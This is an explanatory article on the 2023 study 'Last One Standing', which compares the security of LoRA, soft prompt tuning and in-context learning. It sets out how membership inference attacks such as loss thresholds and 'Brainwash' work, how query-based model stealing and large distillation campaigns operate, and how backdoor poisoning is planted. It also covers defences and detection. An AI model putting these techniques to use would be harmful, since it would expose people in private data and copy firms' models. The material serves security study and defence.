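# "Last One Standing": comparing the privacy and security of soft prompt tuning, LoRA and in-context learning

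## The three adaptation methods and how the study compared them

A large language model learns to predict text from a broad body of writing. A company that wants to use one for a narrower job, such as sorting insurance claims, usually adapts it with its own examples. The model before this step is the base model, the procedure is an adaptation method, and the company's examples are the adaptation data. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, takes a lot of computing power at scale, so methods that need less have become common. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the model's weights. Soft prompt tuning trains a few artificial input vectors. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt and trains nothing. The adaptation data are often private. They may contain medical records or customers' messages, or they may have cost a lot to collect and label.

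*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a firm's choice of method for adapting a model to private data changes what an attacker can do. The team ran the same kinds of attack against soft prompt tuning, LoRA and in-context learning. Rui Wen, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang were then at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, Tianhao Wang at the University of Virginia, and Ahmed Salem at Azure Research, part of Microsoft. Wen is now an assistant professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo. The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2023, and it seems never to have been published at a conference or in a journal. Wen's publication list gives venues for most other papers but only the preprint for this one.

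The study covers three threats. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a given example was in the adaptation data, which for a clinic's model could reveal that a certain person was a patient. In model stealing, the attacker queries the adapted model and trains a copy on its answers. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the adaptation data to plant a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

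### LoRA

Most of a language model consists of weight matrices, large grids of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Full fine-tuning changes every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself, so that a product of two thin matrices can express it. They freeze the original matrix W and add that product:

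W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. BA has the same shape as W, but training can change only the entries of B and A.

GPT2-XL, one of the models in the study, has a width of 1,600, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A square matrix in it therefore has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million. At rank 16, which Wen and colleagues chose, B and A have 25,600 entries each, so training adjusts 51,200 numbers, 2% as many as in the full matrix.

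Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. At each step, the training procedure runs the model on some training samples and adjusts A and B slightly to make the correct labels more probable. BA is multiplied by a constant divided by the rank; Wen and colleagues set both to 16, so the factor is 1. They also trained the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by its weights, which make up a negligible share of the parameters. After training, the owner can add BA to W and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices.

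### Soft prompt tuning

A language model first converts each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, the token's embedding. An ordinary prompt can use only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction by adding a few trainable vectors in front of the embedded input. They passed the whole sequence through the frozen model and adjusted the added vectors until the right answer became more probable. These vectors act like a prompt but need not correspond to any words, and the team found them largely uninterpretable.

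Soft prompt tuning trains a set of vectors, or "virtual tokens", each as wide as an embedding. Wen and colleagues used ten, which in GPT2-XL makes 10 × 1,600 = 16,000 trained values for the whole model. This is less than a third of the number LoRA trains for a single matrix.

Soft prompt tuning, which trains very few parameters, works best on large models. In experiments by Lester and colleagues, it matched full fine-tuning once the model had 11 billion parameters but lagged on smaller models. They used prompts of 100 vectors by default, and for most model sizes, prompts of 20 or more vectors did far better than a single vector. Every model in *Last One Standing* has fewer than 11 billion parameters, the smallest by a factor of almost 90. This may partly explain why soft prompt tuning needed more training samples than LoRA on most of the datasets.

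### In-context learning

The third method leaves the model untouched. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, describe how a model can pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt, each consisting of an input and the desired output, with no change to any weight. A prompt with four demonstrations, in the style that Wen and colleagues used for the DBPedia dataset but with invented articles, looks like this:

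```
Classify each document by its subject: Company, School,
Artist, Athlete, [ten more classes].

Article: Harrow Mills is a flour producer based in Leeds.
Answer: Company

Article: The Red Kettle is a 1987 novel about a lighthouse.
Answer: Book

Article: Lake Orsanen is a freshwater lake in Finland.
Answer: Nature

Article: Ana Ruiz Cobo is a retired middle-distance runner.
Answer: Athlete

Article: Calder Vale is a secondary school in north Wales.
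Answer:
```

The model now assigns a probability to every possible next word. The predicted class is the one whose name has the highest probability, which here should be "School". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses this procedure, and the study follows its prompt formats.

LoRA and soft prompt tuning use the adaptation data to train a set of parameters, and only those parameters are kept. With in-context learning, the data stay in the prompt word for word and are processed again with every query. A poisoned example would be one of four in the prompt, whereas LoRA would train on it repeatedly as one of hundreds. There are therefore good reasons to expect the methods to differ under attack, though which is more vulnerable may depend on the attack.

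In-context learning is also erratic. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters four demonstrations from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Reordering the same four could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Models tend to repeat the labels that appear most often in the prompt and those nearest its end. Any single accuracy figure for four demonstrations is therefore an average of widely varying results.

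### Matching the methods on accuracy

Wen and colleagues used three base models: GPT2 (124 million parameters), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion). All the tasks are text classification on public benchmarks, which stand in for a firm's private data. DBPedia contains short encyclopaedia descriptions in 14 subject classes, and AGNews contains news items in 4. TREC contains questions in 6 classes, based on the type of answer they require, and SST-2 contains film reviews in 2 classes.

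A comparison of these methods has to hold something fixed, and the obvious candidates are the amount of data and the quality of the result. The team chose quality. They first measured how accurate in-context learning was with its demonstrations. Then they adjusted the settings of LoRA and soft prompt tuning, including the number of training samples, until both performed about as well. The amounts of adaptation data that came out of this are very unequal:

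| Dataset | Classes | In-context learning | LoRA | Soft prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 14 | 4 | 300 | 800 |
| AGNews | 4 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| TREC | 6 | 4 | 300 | 900 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 4 | 600 | 1,000 |

Compared with in-context learning, LoRA used 75 times as many examples on DBPedia, and soft prompt tuning used 200 times as many. LoRA and soft prompt tuning each trained for five passes over their examples.

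This comparison suits a firm that needs a classifier of a certain quality and wants to know which method of getting it carries the most risk. It is less useful to a firm that has, say, 300 labelled records and means to use them all, because the experiments change the method and the amount of data together. If an attacker can recognise the four demonstrations more easily than the 300 training samples, the cause might be that the examples sit in the prompt or that there are only four of them. "Last One Standing" favours the second explanation, since earlier studies had found that models trained on less data are more vulnerable to membership inference. Separating the two explanations would take a comparison with equal amounts of data, which the study does not include.

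Wen and colleagues explain their use of only four demonstrations by the limited length of text that the models can take in, but that limit left room for more. GPT2-XL accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and Brown and colleagues typically fitted between 10 and 100 demonstrations into twice that length. For membership inference, Wen and colleagues also tried eight.

The accuracy at which the three methods were compared was probably also modest. With four demonstrations from AGNews, Zhao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 44.6% for the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Guessing would give 25%. Correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels raised the average to 58.0%. If the prompts in *Last One Standing* did about as well, LoRA and soft prompt tuning were compared at an accuracy that few firms would accept in a model they put into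 service. Firms normally train a model to get better results than prompting gives, and Hu and colleagues note that fine-tuning improves GPT-3 considerably over demonstrations alone. The study didn't measure the risks of a LoRA model trained on thousands of records to the best accuracy it can reach.

The study also tested some models and datasets more than others. GPT2-XL is the only model the team attacked on several datasets, and most of the results for GPT2 and LLaMA come from DBPedia alone. The team left SST-2 out of the backdoor tests because, in preliminary runs, poisoning a task with only two classes badly damaged accuracy under every method. A general claim about LoRA therefore rests largely on the results for GPT2-XL and DBPedia.

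### The verdict, the advice and the summary figure

Wen and colleagues conclude that there is "no silver bullet". In-context learning was the most vulnerable to membership inference, LoRA and soft prompt tuning were more vulnerable to backdoors, and model stealing worked against all three.

"Last One Standing" briefly advises firms to choose a method based on the threat that matters in their scenario, and to add privacy defences if they use in-context learning. The authors note that most existing defences were designed for full fine-tuning, but they believe the core of these would carry over to the three methods in the study. They give the example of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one example can change the result. Other groups had already begun to apply it to in-context learning. The authors tested no defences and left that to future work.

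"Last One Standing" also calls its results an "empirical lower bound", because it used well-established attacks and stronger ones exist. The attacks that succeeded therefore show real weaknesses, but a method that resisted an attack might still be vulnerable to a better one.

A summary figure near the start of the paper compares the methods, with one panel for each base model and five axes on which a larger value is better. The appendix defines them as follows:

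- Privacy is 1 minus the share of members (examples that were in the adaptation data) that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.
- Robustness to stealing is 1 minus the agreement, which is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label.
- Backdoor resilience on poisoned inputs is 1 minus the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label.
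- Backdoor resilience on clean inputs is the accuracy that the poisoned model keeps on ordinary test inputs.
- Data efficiency is 4 divided by the number of adaptation examples.

One axis of the figure measures data efficiency, which is not a security property. The score is 4 divided by the number of examples a method uses, and in-context learning always scores 1 because the 4 is its own number of demonstrations. On DBPedia, LoRA scores 4/300, or about 0.013, and soft prompt tuning scores 4/800, or 0.005. "Last One Standing" attributes in-context learning's privacy leakage to the same small number of examples that gives it the top efficiency score. Judging a method by the total area it covers in the figure would therefore add together the benefit of using few examples and the privacy risk that comes with it.

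The scale also needs careful reading. According to the appendix, the team normalised each measure so that the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. If that means the best and worst of the three methods, small differences can look large. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15 for robustness to stealing would become 1, 0.67 and 0. The chart would then show one method as fully robust and another as defenceless, even though all three are easy to copy and the gap between them would hardly matter to anyone choosing a method.

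## Membership inference: telling whether an example was used

Suppose a clinic builds a tool that sorts incoming messages, and its prompt contains four real messages from patients as demonstrations. Someone who already has a copy of a message, perhaps an employer or a relative, wants to know whether it is one of the four. The attacker learns only yes or no, but a yes means the writer is a patient at the clinic, which may reveal a diagnosis. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) give a similar healthcare example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, and add that people can use the same test to check whether a company has put their own data in a prompt.

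### The loss attack

In 2023, Wen and colleagues used one of the simplest attacks available. The attacker has black-box access and sees the model's predicted label and its probabilities. They also know the correct label for the example they are asking about. They submit the example, read the probability p that the model gives to the correct label, and compute the loss:

loss = −log p(correct label)

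The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as p falls. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.60 gives 0.51. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their adaptation data, so the attacker picks a threshold and classifies every example with a loss below it as a member.

The threshold affects how reliable the attacker's list is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are patients. An attacker who finds all 10 but wrongly flags 20% of the others gets a list of 208 names, of which only about 5% are patients. With a stricter threshold, the attacker might find five patients and wrongly flag 1% of the others. That list has about 15 names, and a third of them are patients. The shorter list is more dangerous, even though the average of accuracy on patients and accuracy on non-patients is higher for the longer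 list (90% against about 75%). Wen and colleagues therefore fixed the share of non-members wrongly flagged at 1% and reported the share of members the attacker found, which would also be 1% with random guessing.

For GPT2-XL adapted to DBPedia, they report these averages, over 300 runs for in-context learning and 10 for each of the other methods:

| Method | Share of members found | Privacy score |
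|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0.520 ± 0.237 | 0.480 |
| LoRA | 0.010 ± 0.007 | 0.990 |
| Soft prompt tuning | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.989 |

The privacy score is 1 minus the share of members found. Before normalisation, this score is the privacy axis of the summary figure. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, and for GPT2 and LLaMA on DBPedia.

Each run of in-context learning involved four members and 300 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 0.52, the attacker flags about five texts, of which about two are members. A text picked at random would be a member one time in 76. The spread of 0.237 amounts to about one demonstration, so some prompts leaked much more than others. LoRA had equal numbers of members and non-members, 300 of each if the team tested all the training samples. The attacker would then flag about three of each, which is no better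 than chance.

Wen and colleagues also report that in-context learning leaks 52 times as much as LoRA. This ratio is less precise than it sounds, because LoRA's 0.010 is the chance level. If a slightly better attack found 2% of LoRA's training examples, the ratio would halve, though little would change for the people in the data.

### Few examples, or examples in the prompt

Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of demonstrations. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations are in the prompt. When the attacker submits one as a query, the same text already appears earlier in the prompt with its correct label, which the model can copy. A model adapted with LoRA has to rely on whatever trace the example left in its weights.

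The team tested the effect of size by doubling the number of demonstrations from four to eight, and the attack became less successful. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because with eight demonstrations the dataset is larger and each demonstration also shares the prompt with more competing text.

The 2024 follow-up offers better evidence, although its main purpose was different. Many services return text without probabilities, so an attacker can't compute the loss. Wen and colleagues developed four attacks that need only the text:

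- GAP counts an example as a member if the model labels it correctly.
- Inquiry asks the model whether it has seen the sentence before.
- Repeat supplies the first few words and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the rest.
- Brainwash presents the example with a wrong label again and again, and counts the repetitions needed before the model adopts that label. The model usually holds out longer if the prompt contains the example with its correct label, so the count stands in for the missing probability.

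"Last One Standing" scores these attacks by their advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With a single demonstration in the prompt, Brainwash had an advantage above 0.95 against LLaMA on DBPedia and AGNews, so more than 97% of its answers were right. GAP and Inquiry did little better than guessing against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the best attack still had an advantage above 0.60 on TREC, so hiding the probabilities is not much of a defence.

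The Repeat and Brainwash attacks became weaker as the number of demonstrations rose from one to six. In prompts with six demonstrations, those in the middle were often harder to identify than those at either end. Against GPT-3.5, for example, the advantage was 0.276 for the first demonstration and 0.216 for the third. Dataset size cannot explain this difference, because all six demonstrations belong to the same small dataset. This favours the view that leakage depends on how strongly the model draws on each part of its prompt.

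Longer prompts did not remove the risk. With 16 demonstrations and a later version of GPT-3.5, Brainwash still had an advantage of 0.582 for the last demonstration and 0.456 for the first, or about 79% and 73% correct answers. The later version was more vulnerable than its predecessor when the prompt held more demonstrations, and the team suggests that it may be better at remembering long inputs. If that is right, long prompts may leak more as models get better at using them. Current models can take in hundreds of demonstrations, far more than the 16 tested, and the decline between one and six demonstrations is a poor basis for predicting the risk with prompts that long.

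### When the service picks the demonstrations

All these experiments used a fixed prompt. A service may instead keep a large pool of examples and retrieve the ones most similar to each query, because relevant demonstrations give better answers. This raises the risk, as *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) explains. If a service drew one demonstration at random from 11,000 records, a given record would enter the prompt about once in 11,000 queries. With retrieval, an attacker who submits the record's own text will very probably bring it into the prompt, and a paraphrase usually works too.

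One of their two attacks needs only the service's answers. The attacker asks a question about a document but supplies only its opening, then repeats the question with longer openings. A good answer from a very short opening suggests that the full document was already in the prompt. The team tested this on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, with an attacker who had only paraphrased articles. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 26.5% of members against a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 36.3% against a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The prompts held only one demonstration, which favours the attacker. The attack was weaker against a 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

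The NewsQA pool held about 11,000 records, far more than any adaptation dataset in *Last One Standing*, but its size gave little protection. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on how much data a firm holds. The number of examples in the prompt probably matters, as the earlier tests suggest, but mainly because the examples are in the prompt at all.

### Whether LoRA and soft prompt tuning resist

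The other half of the 2023 finding, that LoRA leaks almost nothing, has held up less well. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) explicitly disputes it. Its main improvement is to compare the adapted model's loss with that of its base model, which is usually public. The plain loss attack confuses examples the model has seen with examples that are merely easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adaptation lowers the loss on one text from 0.4 to 0.3 and on another from 2.0 to 1.2. The plain attack picks the first text as the likelier training example because its final loss is lower, while the comparison picks the second because its loss fell more.

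Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks, with and without a comparison to the base model. On Llama-2 adapted to AGNews, the plain loss attack reached an AUC of 0.648, and adding the comparison raised this to 0.705. The best attack, which uses the least probable words in the text along with the comparison, reached 0.765, meaning it would rank a random member above a random non-member about three times in four. On GPT-2 XL, the model used for most of the 2023 results, the best AUC on the same data was about 0.60.

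The two studies tested quite different situations. For AGNews, Ran and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples, while the 2023 study used 200. Their attacker has a full copy of the adapted model (white-box access). They also trained and scored the model on the whole text of each example, whereas the 2023 attacker sees only the label probabilities, which contain much less information. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it need not reflect the attack's success at a 1% false positive rate.

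Ran and colleagues also write that the 2023 study used only the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which compares the target model's loss with that of another model. The 2023 paper describes a plain loss attack and takes only its way of reporting results from the LiRA literature. This correction strengthens Ran and colleagues' argument, because LoRA had withstood a weaker attack than they supposed.

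*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for LoRA, which makes the two studies easier to compare. The attacker sees the model's probabilities but not its weights. At 1% false positives, the plain loss attack found 2% to 3% of members, not far from the 2023 result. The paper's own attack puts a related example in front of the text and measures how much the model's confidence rises. It rises less for members, because training has already raised it. This attack reached an AUC of 0.813 but found only 9.2% of members at 1% false positives.

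So LoRA is vulnerable to membership inference, but a high AUC can overstate the leakage to an attacker who must avoid false alarms. Percentages can understate it, because nine per cent of a 10,000-record dataset is 900 records, while half of a four-message prompt is only two messages.

The strongest results against LoRA come from *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Michael Backes, with the 2023 study. The attacker had a shadow model, a second model adapted in the same way to different examples from the same source. The attacker uses it to learn how an adapted model behaves on similar texts it was not trained on. Against a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model adapted with LoRA, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.86 on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, and 1.00 on German Wikipedia text.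 When the attacker had only the base model for comparison, the AUC fell to 0.51 and 0.82. LoRA's resistance to membership inference therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can get similar data.

The evidence for soft prompt tuning is more favourable. Ran and colleagues' best attack on it, using Llama-2 and AGNews, reached an AUC of only 0.546. They suggest that it leaks little because it trains so few numbers, 82,000 in their test against 10 million for LoRA. Marek and colleagues got an AUC of 1.00 on both datasets for prefix tuning, a related method that also feeds trained vectors into the model's deeper layers. But their version trained 130 million numbers, over 100 times as many as their LoRA models, so their result is a poor guide to soft prompt tuning that trains 16,000.

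When Marek and colleagues compared models of similar quality, LoRA usually leaked the least. In one such comparison, on GitHub code with differential privacy, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.6 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. The benchmark covers four methods that all involve training, so it does not test LoRA's advantage over in-context learning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the only defence named in the 2023 study, uses a parameter called epsilon to limit how much a single example can affect the outcome. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^epsilon, apart from a small allowance for failure.

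Suppose an attacker flags a certain patient's record 1% of the time when it was not in the data. With an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker can flag it at most about 1.1% of the time when it was in the data. With an epsilon of 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times the original rate, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Experiments are then needed to show whether the record is protected in practice.

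The usual defence for LoRA caps each example's influence on every training step and then adds random noise. When Ran and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 with an epsilon of 10, the best AUC on AGNews dropped from 0.765 to 0.539. Smaller epsilons brought little further gain. The defence also made the model worse, raising the average loss on held-out text from 1.098 to 1.223 at an epsilon of 10 and to 1.969 at 0.1, though they didn't report accuracy. Training took 31 times as long on AGNews, and 7 and 11 times as long on their other two datasets. They consider this impractical. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the added LoRA weights during training, had much smaller drawbacks. A 95% rate cut the best AUC to 0.610 and left the loss on held-out text unchanged.

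Marek and colleagues agree that differential privacy helps but find an epsilon of 8 too weak. Their AUC figures for LoRA show why:

| Attacker's comparison model | Dataset | No differential privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | SAMSum | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Shadow model | German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Base model | SAMSum | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Base model | German Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

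At an epsilon of 8, an attacker who has only the base model does no better than guessing, which fits what Ran and colleagues saw at 10. An attacker with a shadow model still does better than guessing. Individual results are noisy (the German result is worse at 0.1 than at 8), but the averages support this. They also show more leakage when the private data resemble the text that the base model learned from. On such data, LoRA's average AUC against a shadow-model attack was 0.71 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.52 at 0.1. Marek and colleagues recommend strict settings, such as an epsilon below 0.1. Ran and colleagues tested nothing lower than 0.1, and the model's quality suffered most at that value.

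Because in-context learning has no training step to add noise to, one approach uses differential privacy to generate artificial demonstrations from the private examples and puts only those in the prompt. In the 2024 tests by Wen and colleagues, these demonstrations were close to gibberish. They made the Repeat attack little better than guessing, but the Brainwash attack still had an advantage of 0.228.

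Another approach splits the examples among many prompts. A clinic with 40 labelled messages could make ten prompts of four, run each new message through all ten, and count the predicted labels as votes. It then adds random noise to the counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. Each patient's message is in only one prompt, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise can hide that change. Each answer takes ten model calls and uses up some of the privacy guarantee.

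Retrieval makes it harder to guarantee privacy. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that existing methods pick demonstrations at random, which strengthens the guarantee. A service that always retrieves the closest matches loses that benefit, and its guarantee can be used up after a small number of queries. The team also tried a version without noise, which spreads the retrieved examples over several prompts and builds the final answer from the most frequent words in the replies. In most cases it cut the share of members found at low false-positive rates, by as much as a factor of five, but it carries no formal guarantee.

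## Model stealing: copying an adapted model through its answers

In model stealing, an attacker uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. If the attacker sends a firm's classifier an unlabelled news item and gets back "Sports", the attacker now has a labelled training example. About a thousand of these may be enough to train another classifier, and the attacker never needs to see the adaptation data. The firm loses the advantage it paid for in data and labelling.

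### How the study copied its models

Wen and colleagues gave this attacker the same black-box access as in their membership inference tests, but the attack uses only the predicted label, so it also works on services that hide their probabilities. They assumed the attacker knows the base model, which they consider reasonable because base models differ recognisably in performance.

The attacker trains a copy, called the surrogate model, starting from the target's base model. The surrogate always uses LoRA, at rank 16 and for five passes over the data, whichever method the target's owner chose. A LoRA target therefore shares its base model, method and training settings with the surrogate, which might make it slightly easier to copy than the other targets. The team ran the attack five times on each target, with different random seeds.

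The attacker's unlabelled inputs were either real text from the same distribution as the adaptation data, such as other DBPedia descriptions for a DBPedia classifier, or text generated by GPT-3.5. For each dataset, the team asked GPT-3.5 one hundred times for a list of twenty items, which gave 2,000 inputs. They requested film reviews for SST-2 and sentences from news articles for AGNews, naming the four topics. An attacker who uses generated text needs only a rough idea of what the classifier sorts, not data from the owner's field.

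Wen and colleagues measured success by agreement, which counts a match between surrogate and target even when both labels are wrong. On DBPedia, 1,000 real inputs produced over 80% agreement for GPT2, GPT2-XL and LLaMA, and generated inputs did about as well. In a comparison on all four datasets, using 2,000 queries and GPT2-XL, real text was usually slightly better. According to the figure captions, generated text did better on AGNews when the target used in-context learning, and on TREC when it used soft prompt tuning. The attack worked against all three adaptation methods, so the test gives little reason to prefer one of them.

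### What 80% agreement means

Agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two models would have matched anyway. Take 100 test inputs and two models that are each right on 90 of them. Each is wrong on 10, so there are at most 20 inputs on which either is wrong. On the other 80 or more, both give the correct label and therefore agree. In general, for models with accuracies a and b:

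agreement ≥ a + b − 1

Two firms that had never heard of each other could reach 80% agreement simply because both had built good classifiers.

The same level of agreement is stronger evidence of copying if the target is inaccurate. Suppose the target is right on only 60 of the 100 inputs. A flawless classifier would match it on those 60. A surrogate that matches it on 80 must have reproduced at least 20 of its 40 errors, which accuracy alone can't explain. The targets in the study were probably only modestly accurate, so some surrogates may well have copied errors in this way. But the surrogate and the target also share a base model and may have inherited some of the same errors from it. Agreement can also be higher because the target favors one label. If it answers "World" for 60% of news items, a surrogate that always answers "World" will agree with it 60% of the time.

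A baseline would help to separate these effects. The team could have trained a second surrogate from the same base model on the same 1,000 inputs, but with labels from another source. The difference in agreement with the target would then show what the target's answers contributed. Wen and colleagues report no such baseline, although GPT-3.5 could easily have labelled the sentences it wrote. They do report that, as the number of queries rose, the surrogates' accuracy followed nearly the same trend as their agreement with the target. This would be expected if the surrogates were mostly learning the task, but it doesn't rule out copying.

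The missing baseline also affects the stealing axis of the summary figure, which scores 1 minus agreement before normalisation, so 80% agreement scores 0.20. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree at least 80% of the time, so they would score 0.20 or lower. The axis is reasonable for comparing adaptation methods that the team had matched on accuracy. It is less reliable for comparing base models, because a more accurate one can look easier to steal.

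### What the attacker gains

The attacker's 1,000 queries on DBPedia outnumber the labelled examples used to build any of the targets, which range from four demonstrations for in-context learning to 800 samples for soft prompt tuning. Wen and colleagues reply that unlabelled inputs are much cheaper to obtain than labelled ones. This is convincing if the labels come from radiologists or lawyers, but less so for the in-context learning target, because someone who knows the base model and the class names could write four demonstrations in a few minutes. The prompt might still be worth copying, since the choice and order of demonstrations can change accuracy a great deal and a good prompt may have taken a long time to find.

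The answers contain little information. Each DBPedia label is one of 14 classes, so it carries at most log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, and a thousand labels carry less than 500 bytes. Most of the surrogate's ability must therefore come from the public base model and the text of the queries, neither of which belongs to the owner. A firm that has trained on thousands of expert labels has more to lose, but the study didn't test that case.

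### Better-trained targets and unknown base models

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, attacked more valuable targets, though these classify images rather than text. They made the targets by adapting a vision model with LoRA on five public datasets, reaching accuracies of 86% to 99%. The attacker knows only the class names. A language model turns these into varied descriptions, an image generator produces images from the descriptions, and the attacker sends up to 10,000 of the images to the target.

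The team defined success as the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's. They also tested an attacker who has to start from a different base model, which the 2023 study did not. These are the results for the more elaborate of their two attacks:

| Dataset | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 83.1% | 56.9% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 96.6% | 76.1% |
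| Food | 88.5% | 48.9% |
| Flowers | 88.7% | 62.0% |

The 96.6% result comes from an attacker who had the same base model as the target, although the paper's abstract mentions it alongside attacks with a different one. Knowing the base model clearly helped, but some of the gap may have arisen because the substitute model was trained on a smaller image collection, which may have made it a weaker starting point. Still, the 2023 results probably overstate what an attacker could do without knowing the base model. A firm that builds on a public model has some reason not to disclose which one it used.

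Returning only labels and hiding the probabilities helped less. On the bird dataset, it lowered the accuracy of the surrogate produced by the simpler attack from 75.4% to 67.0%.

These results also suggest that the difference Wen and colleagues saw in 2023 between text and images came mainly from the generators then available. They thought generated queries worked unusually well for text, because copying an image classifier without real data had taken far more queries. They cited an earlier method that trains its own image generator. With 10,000 queries, Wang and colleagues got less than 3% accuracy from that method on every dataset, while on four of the five datasets their own attack, using a modern generator, did better than attacks that used three million real images.

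The success rate has the same weakness as agreement. The elaborate attack first trains a surrogate on generated images, each labelled with the class name used to generate it. It then queries the target only on images where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain or differs from that label. Some of the surrogate's accuracy therefore does not come from the target, but the success rate still counts it as stolen.

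Wang and colleagues also checked how closely a good copy matches its target on unfamiliar inputs. To get as close to a perfect copy as they could, they trained a surrogate from a different base model on the target's own training data. Its predictions matched the target's more closely on test images from the same task than on general web images. High agreement on DBPedia descriptions is likewise weak evidence of how similarly a copy and its target would handle a legal contract.

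### Copying whole answers

A query to a model that writes text reveals far more information than a query to a classifier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes distillation as prompting one model and training another on its responses. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. When a competitor does it without permission, it is model stealing on a much larger scale.

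Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of running such campaigns against its Claude models. By its count, DeepSeek made over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The campaigns targeted skills such as programming and using software tools. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024.

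The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. The number of queries shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. This is the baseline problem again, with much more at stake. The Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the improvement as the central question.

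Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers usually show customers only a summary. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a news report on Anthropic's defences, the company trained copies on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so full reasoning is clearly valuable to a copier. Without the same model's score before this training, though, we can't tell how much distillation added overall.

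### Monitoring, limits and altered answers

Anthropic's detection depends on patterns across many accounts, because a request for careful data analysis looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic reports that new accounts replace banned ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying with ordinary customers' requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that the methods for eliciting reasoning also have harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

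This kind of monitoring offers little protection to a small classifier. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, so two of them could have sent the 1,000 queries used to copy the DBPedia models. A customer with a thousand documents to sort would send the same number. A limit of 100 queries a day would delay both the attacker and the customer by ten days.

The large providers have had more success in protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut data harvesting by around 90 to 99 percent. 许 reports that the measures include classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and gave up significant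 revenue by refusing distillers' business. It made these changes together, so the overall figure doesn't show the effect of usage limits alone.

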